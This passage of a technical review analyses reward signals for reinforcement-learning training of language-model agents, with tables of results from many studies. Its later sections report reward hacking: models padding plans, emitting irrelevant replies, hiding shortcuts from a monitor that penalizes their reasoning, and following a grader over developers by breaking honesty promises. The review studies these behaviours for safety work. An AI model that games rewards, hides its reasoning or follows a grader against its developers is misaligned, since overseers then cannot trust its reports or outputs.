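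The scale of the rewards could also have changed, since different models' log-probabilities may vary by different amounts. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of scale separately by keeping the average turn reward within a chosen range. With averages between 0.3 and 1.0, well above the usual 0.2, Qwen3-4B did 3.4% worse than PPO, but Qwen2.5-7B still did 3.1% better. So larger rewards alone probably don't explain the 7B policy's fall to 30.

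An outdated copy of the policy did much less harm than a different model. When Xie and colleagues used a copy of the starting policy for all 500 steps, both trained policies still outperformed PPO.

These results are consistent with the shaping theorem, which allows any potential, including one computed by another model, because the theorem is about which policy is best, while the experiments measure how much a policy improves in a few hundred updates. But the results complicate evaluation, since a separate or stronger scoring model can judge trajectories better and still provide a worse reward for training the policy.

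### Gains in successful and failed attempts

*InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information gain should count in failed attempts as well as successful ones. Its agent reads a long document in chunks, keeps notes of up to 1,024 tokens, and answers from its final notes. The gain, computed once per trajectory, is how much the final notes raise the gold answer's log-probability per token compared with no notes. The trainer uses the gain only if the agent's answer is correct. It normalizes the gains among the successful trajectories for the same question and adds 0.2 times the result to the outcome reward.

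After 120 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the signal scored 2 to 3 points higher than with outcome-only training on three of four long-document benchmarks. On the fourth, every version scored below 0.3%. Removing the separate normalization eliminated most of the improvement. On CorpusQA, which requires combining evidence from many documents, the score fell from 19.5 to 16.1, slightly below the 16.4 of outcome-only training.

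Han and colleagues then tried applying the gain only to failed trajectories, and also to all trajectories. In both cases, validation accuracy rose at first and then collapsed midway through training. They argue that the notes in failed trajectories become too noisy to learn from.

This seems to conflict with IGPO and CIGPO, which reward useful turns in failed attempts. The results probably differ because the methods reward different tokens. In *InfoMem*, every token the agent wrote in a trajectory receives the same advantage, including those in the final answer. If all eight attempts at a question fail, the one with the best notes gets a positive advantage, so training also makes its wrong answer more likely. When IGPO rewards a good search in a failed attempt, the answer turn still receives only the outcome reward. The collapse is therefore evidence against rewarding whole failed trajectories,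 but not necessarily against rewarding individual turns.

Han and colleagues also removed the outcome reward. Training accuracy then kept improving only when they restricted the gain to successful trajectories. They take this as evidence that the gain can guide learning without an outcome reward, but the outcome still determines which trajectories get the gain. When only one attempt succeeds, *InfoMem* skips the normalization and uses the raw gain. If that gain is positive and the seven failures receive 0, GRPO gives the success an advantage of √7 (about 2.65) whatever the size of the gain, which is the same advantage an outcome reward would give it.

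### The CIGPO collapse

Dou compared CIGPO with outcome-only GRPO in a much smaller experiment. Both runs used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 1,000 training questions from HotpotQA and 200 training steps, which took about two and a half hours on two graphics cards. The outcome reward was the answer's word overlap with the gold answer, or −2 if the answer was badly formatted. The table gives the average overlap on the 1,000 test questions, counting badly formatted answers as 0.

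| Step | Outcome only: overlap | Outcome only: broken format | CIGPO: overlap | CIGPO: broken format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 59.1% | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% |

The two methods performed equally well at step 50, but the outcome-only run then deteriorated. At step 100, its agent still retrieved evidence in 96% of its attempts, but 88% of its outputs had no answer in the required tags. By step 150, it was producing garbled text in several scripts and had stopped retrieving anything. In the training log from step 200, the average reward is exactly −2, and every advantage and the reward-driven part of the update are 0.

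Advantage collapse explains why the model could not recover. It doesn't fully explain why the model began producing garbled text, because in a group with one valid output and one broken one, GRPO makes the broken one less likely. Training also included a small bonus for random output. Once most groups had identical rewards, little opposed this bonus except a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the original model broke the format 59% of the time. The bonus may therefore have contributed to the garbled text.

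Available memory limited each group to two trajectories, which made collapse far more likely. If 90.5% of outputs break the format, regardless of the question, then both outputs in a group of two break it 82% of the time, while all the outputs in a group of sixteen break it only 20% of the time. Dou acknowledges that the small group size may have partly caused the collapse.

The comparison also used only one run of each method. Even if each method collapsed in half of its runs, a quarter of such comparisons would show outcome-only training collapsing and CIGPO surviving.

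Most of CIGPO's improvement over the starting model came from better formatting. The overlap among valid outputs alone, calculated by dividing the average overlap by the share of valid outputs, was 0.62 before training and 0.59 at step 200. This comparison is imperfect because the starting model may have formatted its answers properly mainly on easier questions, but it gives no sign that the agent became better at using evidence. The exact-match rate fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200, even as the average overlap rose.

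Dou writes that the choice of signal (information gain, a learned score or a simpler heuristic) "may be secondary" to the variation it adds, but no run tests this. In a preliminary experiment, Dou limited the gains to ±0.5 and normalized them jointly with the outcomes. The gains then had almost no variance, and only 2% of the outputs were correct. This result fits the idea that variation matters, but the loss of information could also explain it, since a signal with almost no variance carries almost no information.

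### Control rewards

A trainer can separate the information in a signal from its variation by replacing the signal with a *control reward* that keeps some of the signal's properties and removes others. The control reward is like a placebo in a drug trial.

| What replaces the gains | What remains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers with the same mean and spread | Variation | All information about the turns |
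| Gains shuffled among the turns of one trajectory | The trajectory's total | Which turn earned the gain |
| Gains shuffled between trajectories at the same turn number | The typical gain at each turn | Which trajectory searched better |
| The same constant for every turn | A payment for each turn | Variation between turns |

If random numbers worked as well as the real gains, variation alone could explain the gains' benefit. If shuffling the gains among the turns of each trajectory made no difference, their total would matter but not which turn received which gain.

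The ablations that Dou proposes for future work include a run with a constant reward. In CIGPO, this run would not answer the main question. The trainer normalizes the gains separately, so a constant becomes 0 for every turn and adds no variation. Random or shuffled gains would be a better control.

### When random rewards improve a model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can learn from a random reward, even though one might expect such a reward to raise and lower the probability of each action equally often and so teach nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve mathematics problems with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500.

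| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Using the required answer format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters as much improvement as correct ones. The result depends heavily on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test.

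*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping. Suppose the trainer stops changing a token's probability once it has moved 20% from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, so clipping limits only its decreases, stopping them at 0.72. Random rewards therefore make such a token more likely on balance, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these include reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

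*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. Random rewards might therefore help the model retrieve answers it had memorized.

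Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that greater predictability alone does not improve accuracy. They also report improvements outside contaminated settings. In their account, stronger models benefit more because a larger share of their answers is correct, so random rewards do less damage.

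But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the quality of the answers cannot be the whole explanation. It compares two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model, only 5 billion training tokens apart, after training both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so the difference must come from the model being trained.

The cause is still disputed, but the results show that a control run is necessary regardless, and that it is informative only for the model and test used. Wang and colleagues, Dou, and Han and colleagues all used Qwen2.5 models, but not the mathematics version, and searching is a different task. Random rewards may therefore not help these models at all, but nobody can tell from the existing comparisons.

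### Substitutes for a control

None of the studies of turn-level rewards discussed here includes a run with random or shuffled turn rewards, but a few include something close. Han and colleagues kept the form of the reward but changed its content by rewarding notes that made the question, rather than the answer, more probable. The agent learned to copy the question into its notes and scored 26.2 on a synthetic question-answering benchmark, compared with 36.8 for the original reward and 34.7 for outcome-only training. Similarly, the gains from another model in TIPS varied from turn to turn but made the 7B policy worse, and in *IG-Search* a comparison with an empty context eliminated the benefit of the reward.

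These results show that a signal's content can matter a great deal, but not how much of a good signal's benefit comes from its content. A substitute that pushes training in a bad direction will do worse than the real signal, even if the real signal contributes only variation. Measuring the contribution of content therefore requires a neutral substitute.

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) had a language model score each step of an agent's attempt to fix code that did not compile. The scores changed how the update was divided among the steps, but not the total weight or the trajectory's reward. If every trajectory in a group had the same reward, every advantage was still 0, so the scores could not help by breaking ties.

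Training from the same checkpoint reached 53.0% accuracy with these scores and 48.0% without them. The average number of steps fell from 23.5 to 17.0. This is better evidence for the value of credit assignment than the information-gain experiments, but it is limited. The evaluation had 400 tasks, so the improvement amounts to 20 more repairs, with a standard error of about 14 if the two sets of results are independent. The scorer also penalized repetitive steps, so the shorter attempts are partly a direct result of the scoring, like the fall in entropy under IGPO. Shuffling the scores among the steps would show whether it mattered which steps received more weight.

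### Do offline scores predict training?

Training runs are expensive, so it would be useful to choose a reward by testing it on logged trajectories. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) reports a case in which a common test of this kind failed to predict how well a reward would work in training. Two reward models for software-engineering agents improved the success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when each was used to pick the best of 32 attempts at a task. When they were used as training rewards, the first gave steady improvement, while the second made training unstable and eventually caused it to collapse.

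Picking the best attempt depends only on which score is highest, but training uses every score. Suppose that two correct attempts score 0.9 and 0.2, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.5. Selecting the highest score gives a correct attempt. But the AUROC is only 0.5, and GRPO would give the correct attempt that scored 0.2 an advantage of −1.4, the lowest in the group.

The AUROCs of the two reward models differed by 0.095, and the model with the higher AUROC had about a third of the other's calibration error. Shum and colleagues conclude that AUROC and calibration matter for training as well as selection. This is plausible, but the experiment compared only two models, which differed in both respects, so it cannot show which difference was responsible. The AUROC also pools attempts at 500 different tasks, so part of the gap in AUROC may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

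On SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 21.0% of tasks, while one trained on test results alone solved 33.3%. An agent trained with a better reward model solved 33.0%, and one trained on that model's score and the test results together solved 35.7%.

A signal can also score well offline and still lead to poor training. Han and colleagues tested whether their gain could rank a passage that supports an answer above two copies altered to include false facts. They scored each measure by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position it gave the true passage. The gain scored 0.977, against 0.611 for random guessing and at most 0.792 for measures based on attention or text similarity. Yet training collapsed when the trainer applied the gain to failed trajectories. The offline score does not depend on which trajectories receive the reward, so it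 was the same whether or not failed ones did.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a language model scores an attempt on a scale. The method averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. In an offline test, a finer scale raised the share of correctly ordered pairs of coding attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%. Compared with outcome rewards, using the method as a training reward reduced the amount of experience needed by a factor of about 1.8 on robot tasks, but only about 1.1 on mathematics. These results do not show whether the better ordering improved training, because the ordering was tested on different tasks and the training comparison did not include a coarser scale.

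A proper test would train policies with many signals under the same conditions and compare the policies' final accuracy with the signals' offline scores. Ten signals would be too few, because even a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

### Seeds and baselines

Random choices during training can also make two runs of the same method end with different accuracies. In *IG-Search*, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If IGPO varied as much, chance could easily explain the 0.9-point advantage of gain alone over outcome alone at 7B, but not the 6.8-point advantage of the combined reward. But methods that sometimes collapse can vary much more between runs, and Wang and colleagues give no error bars for these averages.

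Test conditions can affect scores as much as training does. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated published mathematics models with matched sampling budgets, prompts and dataset versions. Several widely cited improvements shrank substantially or disappeared. For two models, the reported and re-evaluated scores on one competition differed by 7.9 and 6.1 points, about as much as the combined reward added to IGPO at 7B.

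An untrained baseline can also look weak merely because of its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Similarly, a search agent that breaks the required format most of the time at first, like Dou's, can improve without getting better at searching. A fairer baseline would give the untrained model a few correctly formatted examples.

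Methods trained for the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation. Xie and colleagues estimate that GRPO needs about 3.5 times as much computation per step as PPO, a far larger difference than the 12% that scoring the turns adds in TIPS. For a method whose main benefit may be avoiding collapsed groups, the most informative baseline would use the extra computation for larger groups with outcome rewards alone.

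## What happens when a model is trained hard on the signal

Training on a signal makes the policy produce more of whatever scores highly, including behavior that was rare or absent in the logged trajectories. The same signal can therefore improve a model at first and damage it later.

### How a signal stops tracking success

In the earlier log of 1,000 trajectories, 500 correct ones have a signal of 1, 499 incorrect ones have a signal of 0, and one incorrect one uses a trick that gives it a signal of 2. If the trainer maximizes the average signal minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, then by a standard result the best policy gives each trajectory its original probability times exp(w × signal), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A weaker penalty makes w larger.

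| w | Mean signal | Correct | Using the trick | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 87.0% | 1.3% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 88.7% | 9.7% | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 55.3% | 44.6% | 0.003 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 14.4% | 85.6% | Near 0 |

Moderate training on this signal works very well, but harder training ruins the model. The mean signal rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the damage. The AUROC falls much earlier than the success rate. At w = 4, the policy is still more accurate than at w = 2, but most of its remaining failures use the trick, so failures now tend to score higher than successes.

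The AUROC can also fall because the agent has improved. If an agent learns to write good queries every time, all its attempts at a question will have similar signals, and its remaining failures will come from misreading the documents. The within-question AUROC then moves toward 0.5. A decline toward 0.5 is therefore ambiguous without another measure of the agent's performance, though an AUROC well below 0.5 is a clear warning.

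### Long queries and abandoned searches

The ablations in *IG-Search* show two ways an information-gain reward can go wrong within 200 training steps. Accuracy is the average exact-match rate on seven question sets.

| Version of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.430 |
| No limit on extreme gains | 0.420 |
| Bonus on every token of the trajectory | 0.413 |
| Bonus not divided by query length | 0.408 |
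| No information-gain reward | 0.403 |
| Negative gains at full strength | 0.391 |

When the trainer did not divide the bonus by the query's length, the agent wrote abnormally long queries, and the reward lost about four-fifths of its benefit. *IG-Search* attributes the long queries to the fact that every token receives the bonus, so a longer query gets a larger total.

This explanation is incomplete. In an exact policy-gradient update, giving every token of a query the same bonus has the same effect in expectation as rewarding the query once, whatever its length. Dividing by the length therefore favors short queries when the gain is positive. Without the division, training can favor longer queries if their extra words retrieve better pages, for instance by listing several possible answers. Removing the division also makes the bonus eight times larger for an eight-token query, and raising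 the weight of the gain above its default hurt accuracy in a separate test. Dividing every bonus by the same fixed number would show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the larger weight.

Counting negative gains in full, instead of multiplying them by 0.1 as the default does, did more damage than removing the information-gain reward altogether. An agent that stops searching avoids further penalties for bad searches. The default and full-penalty versions made similar numbers of searches for about 30 steps, after which the default settled at about 1.85 per attempt and the full-penalty version declined steadily toward 1.0.

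Suppose a second search is equally likely to have a gain of 1 or −1. If negative gains count in full, its average reward is 0. By default, they are multiplied by 0.1, which raises the average to 0.45. The default therefore rewards some searches that are useless on average, which could encourage needless searching. The trained agent showed little sign of this, making fewer searches on one-fact questions than the agent trained without the gain.

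The average gain per search could have risen even as the agent abandoned useful searches and became worse at multi-step questions. At the end of the default run, first searches had an average gain of 0.92 and second searches 0.32. The agent averaged 1.85 searches per attempt, mostly first and second ones, so the average gain across all searches was about 0.64. If it had stopped after the first search in every attempt, that average would have risen to 0.92.

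### Questions that change the agent's next action

InfoPO rewards the agent when feedback changes what it does next, whether or not the change is useful, so its reward should be easier to exploit than one based on the gold answer. Kong and colleagues found that performance was stable when this reward had a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, but dropped substantially at 2.0. They attribute the drop to the agent seeking feedback rather than finishing the task.

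Most of the improvement from training on both the gain and the outcome reward disappears when the outcome reward is removed. Averaged over 13 scores from three benchmarks, the language model Qwen3-4B scored 0.326 before training, 0.481 after training on both rewards, and 0.319 after training on the gain alone. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.267 to 0.312 with the gain alone, and to 0.455 with both.

Kong and colleagues also looked for an exploit in which the agent asks broad questions to draw out long replies. They distinguished *targeted clarifications*, which ask for specific information the task needs, such as an order number, from *generic open questions*, such as "Could you tell me more?" They then compared the full InfoPO method with a version that lacks the gate, the part that reduces the weight of the gain when outcomes in a group vary.

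| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted share of the top 10% of gains | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic share of the top 10% of gains | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Mean gain, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Mean gain, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, at matched response length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Correlation of gain with response length | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Turns per attempt | 10.4 | 13.5 |
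| Average response length | 105.3 | 140.7 |

The comparison at matched length is the most useful, because the shares in the top 10% also depend on how often the agent asks each kind of question. With the gate, targeted questions earned 0.319 more than generic ones with responses of similar length. Without it, they earned 0.055 less. The second difference is small, and Kong and colleagues give no error bars, so the advantage of targeted questions may have disappeared rather than reversed.

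The gate changes the gain's weight but not its formula, so the same formula distinguished good questions from vague ones after one training run but not after another. Either the questions changed, or the two policies assigned probabilities differently, since each policy scored its own conversations. Scoring both sets of conversations with one fixed model would separate these explanations.

A generic question is not necessarily an exploit, since "How can I help you today?" may be the best way to open a conversation, and the reply should strongly affect the next action. But the version without the gate also took longer and scored lower on average across the benchmarks (0.400 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.455 with the gate). The gate never exceeds 0.5, so removing it probably at least doubled the weight of the gain. Testing a constant gate with the same average value would show whether the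 adjustment to each group matters or only the lower weight.

### The claim that IGPO cannot be hacked

Wang and colleagues write in the first version of their paper that IGPO's information-gain reward is "not subject to reward hacking". They base this on models trained only on that reward, which did about as well as models trained only on outcomes. They argue that an unstable reward would have collapsed without outcome supervision, and that theirs did not because it depends on the gold answer.

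This is good evidence that no severe hacking occurred in those runs. The reward did not include the final answer's overlap with the gold answer, so that score was an independent check. The reward should also be somewhat robust to hacking, because the agent does not see the gold answer and usually has to find evidence or guess well to make it more probable. Raw gains also telescope, so the agent cannot build up reward by repeatedly losing and regaining confidence.

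However, runs of one length on two sizes of one model cannot show that a reward is immune to hacking. The failures in IG-Search occurred with a reward that also depended on the gold answer. Han and colleagues' InfoMem reward depends on it too, and training collapsed when they applied the reward to failed attempts, although noise may explain the collapse better than hacking does.

Average accuracy can also hide milder exploits. An agent that lists "Bundy, Gacy or Dahmer" in its notes before searching could earn a gain without finding any evidence. Listing these guesses could also raise its accuracy slightly, so comparing final scores would not reveal the exploit. Recomputing the gain without the agent's reasoning, as in CIGPO's formula, would reveal it.

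### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

A policy can also exploit the mistakes of a process reward model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on the human step labels of PRM800K, and it performed well offline. The solutions it chose from 1,024 per problem in a standard mathematics set were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, slightly above the best score reported with the benchmark, 56.5.

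Cheng and colleagues then used the scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The usual approach credits each reasoning step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. With this approach, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model averaged around 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. Their alternative bases each reasoning step's credit on the lowest score from that step onward, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one.

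Suppose a solution has three planning steps, a wrong calculation and another calculation based on it. The table leaves out the comparison with other attempts.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| More planning | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| More planning | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Dependent calculation | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

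The sum encourages the first planning steps and discourages the calculations. If the model stopped after planning, its total would rise from 1.4 to 2.4, and each further planning step would add another 0.8. In training, the model learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it.

Scoring a trajectory by its lowest step score removes the reward for padding, because extra planning steps cannot raise that score. But it still rewards leaving out a step that might be wrong. In the example, planning alone would score 0.8 instead of −0.6.

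Training with the minimum process reward was stable at first and averaged 49.3% at its best checkpoint, compared with 48.3% for rewarding only correct answers. At step 270, however, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising. The model had learned to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that used only process rewards.

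Subtracting the group's average step reward from each step's reward led to another exploit. Like the group normalization of information gains, this subtraction penalized attempts with more steps. The model eventually put its whole solution into a single very long step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps separately.

Training with the minimum stayed stable when correct answers were added for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, and the best average rose to 53.3%. Most of this improvement came from one small test, on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Judging from the scores, the test has 40 problems, so the increase is nine more correct answers. The evidence that correct answers for a small share of the training problems prevent collapse is stronger than the evidence for a 4-point gain in accuracy.

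Another run, which used Qwen2.5-7B and doubled the process rewards, collapsed despite producing correct answers. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check. Rewards and accuracy dropped sharply at step 365. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions no outcome reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition measure did not detect.

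Taking the minimum is less suitable for search, because an agent can still find the answer after a useless search, whereas one wrong step can invalidate a proof. If an agent's searches had gains of 0.05 and 0.45, the minimum would credit it with only 0.05. Summing raw gains is also less dangerous than summing step scores, because the intermediate values cancel and leave only the difference between the final and initial values.

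### Penalties on written reasoning

Training can also weaken a signal by penalizing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

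During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty probably caused the change, because the terms stayed about as common in a similar run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning.

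The 61% fall is in how often the model used certain terms, not in how many shortcuts it admitted to. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. With a monitor that counted hacking-related terms, the model would have appeared to improve greatly while it was taking more shortcuts.

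Before training, the model's written reasoning mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, which made it a good signal of them. Penalizing what the model wrote made that signal less reliable. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize the content of a model's reasoning. An intermediate reward from a judge that reads the agent's reasoning risks the same problem, because the agent can raise its score by changing what it writes instead of what it does.

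### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

The hacks described so far could all arise by trial and error. A model that has learned to reason about its grader (the process that scores its outputs) could also look for exploits deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for such *reward-seeking* in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

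Ordinary tests cannot easily detect reward-seeking, because a model that optimizes for a high score behaves the same way as one that optimizes for doing the task well whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of synthetic documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. They used documents instead of a prompt because a model might treat a prompt as false or identify it as a test.

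Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the documents, the leadership's preference was always the opposite of the grader's, so a model that followed its developers would have shown a difference in the other direction. The late version mostly followed the grader. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance cannot explain the increase from 16 to 78 points.

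A broader test used 14 coding evaluations and harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to follow the grader over users or developers rose during training, by amounts that varied across evaluations. When the documents gave two other parties conflicting preferences, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to the documents in general.

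Højmark and colleagues' results suggest another reason to distrust tests on old logs, though they did not study intermediate rewards and their results come from training checkpoints rather than a released model. A model may earn a high process score early in training because it reasons well, and later earn the same score because it has learned what the process reward model scores highly. The difference would show only in cases where the score does not match the quality of the reasoning.

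Reading the model's reasoning would catch some of these cases. In tests of reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

### What to monitor during training

The easiest way for a trainer to watch for these failures is to track response length, repetition, the number of searches and the share of attempts that reach the length limit. These are worth recording at every step, separately for correct and incorrect attempts. In the run with doubled process rewards, the share of correct solutions that were highly repetitive was zero until step 361, four steps before the collapse. Cheng and colleagues saved checkpoints every 50 steps, so a trainer who looked only at those would have missed the warning.

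The trainer also needs a measure of success that is not part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues trained on process rewards alone but still recorded whether the final answers were correct, so they could see at step 270 that the reward no longer tracked correctness. If the outcome is already part of the reward, the trainer needs another measure, such as the share of supporting sentences that the agent retrieves. In Zou and colleagues' experiments on self-locking, for example, the outcome reward could rise while the agent's questions became no more informative.

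A summary of the whole run can miss a serious decline. Kong and colleagues count a run as collapsed if its final score is less than half its best, so a fall from 60% to 35% would not qualify. They also report the drop from the best score to the final one, which would show such a decline.

The trainer should also repeat the within-question comparison throughout training, using new attempts from the current policy. Scoring them with a frozen model, like the one Dou uses in CIGPO, keeps the scores from step 50 and step 200 on the same scale.

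New attempts also need new step labels, because old labels do not cover new exploits. The most efficient approach is to label some turns chosen at random and some with the highest signals. In the example at the start of this section, 1.3% of trajectories use the trick when w is 2. A random sample of 100 trajectories would include none of these about 27% of the time, but the highest-scoring trajectories would all use the trick. Labelers should not see the signal, because it could influence their judgment.

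Any of these measures can become less useful once it is part of the reward. The repetition measure stopped working when Cheng and colleagues used it to withhold rewards, and the Google model's reasoning became less informative under a penalty. Using a measure to choose the best checkpoint optimizes for it much less strongly, but still inflates that checkpoint's score. A trainer therefore needs at least two measures, one to decide when to stop and another to judge the result.
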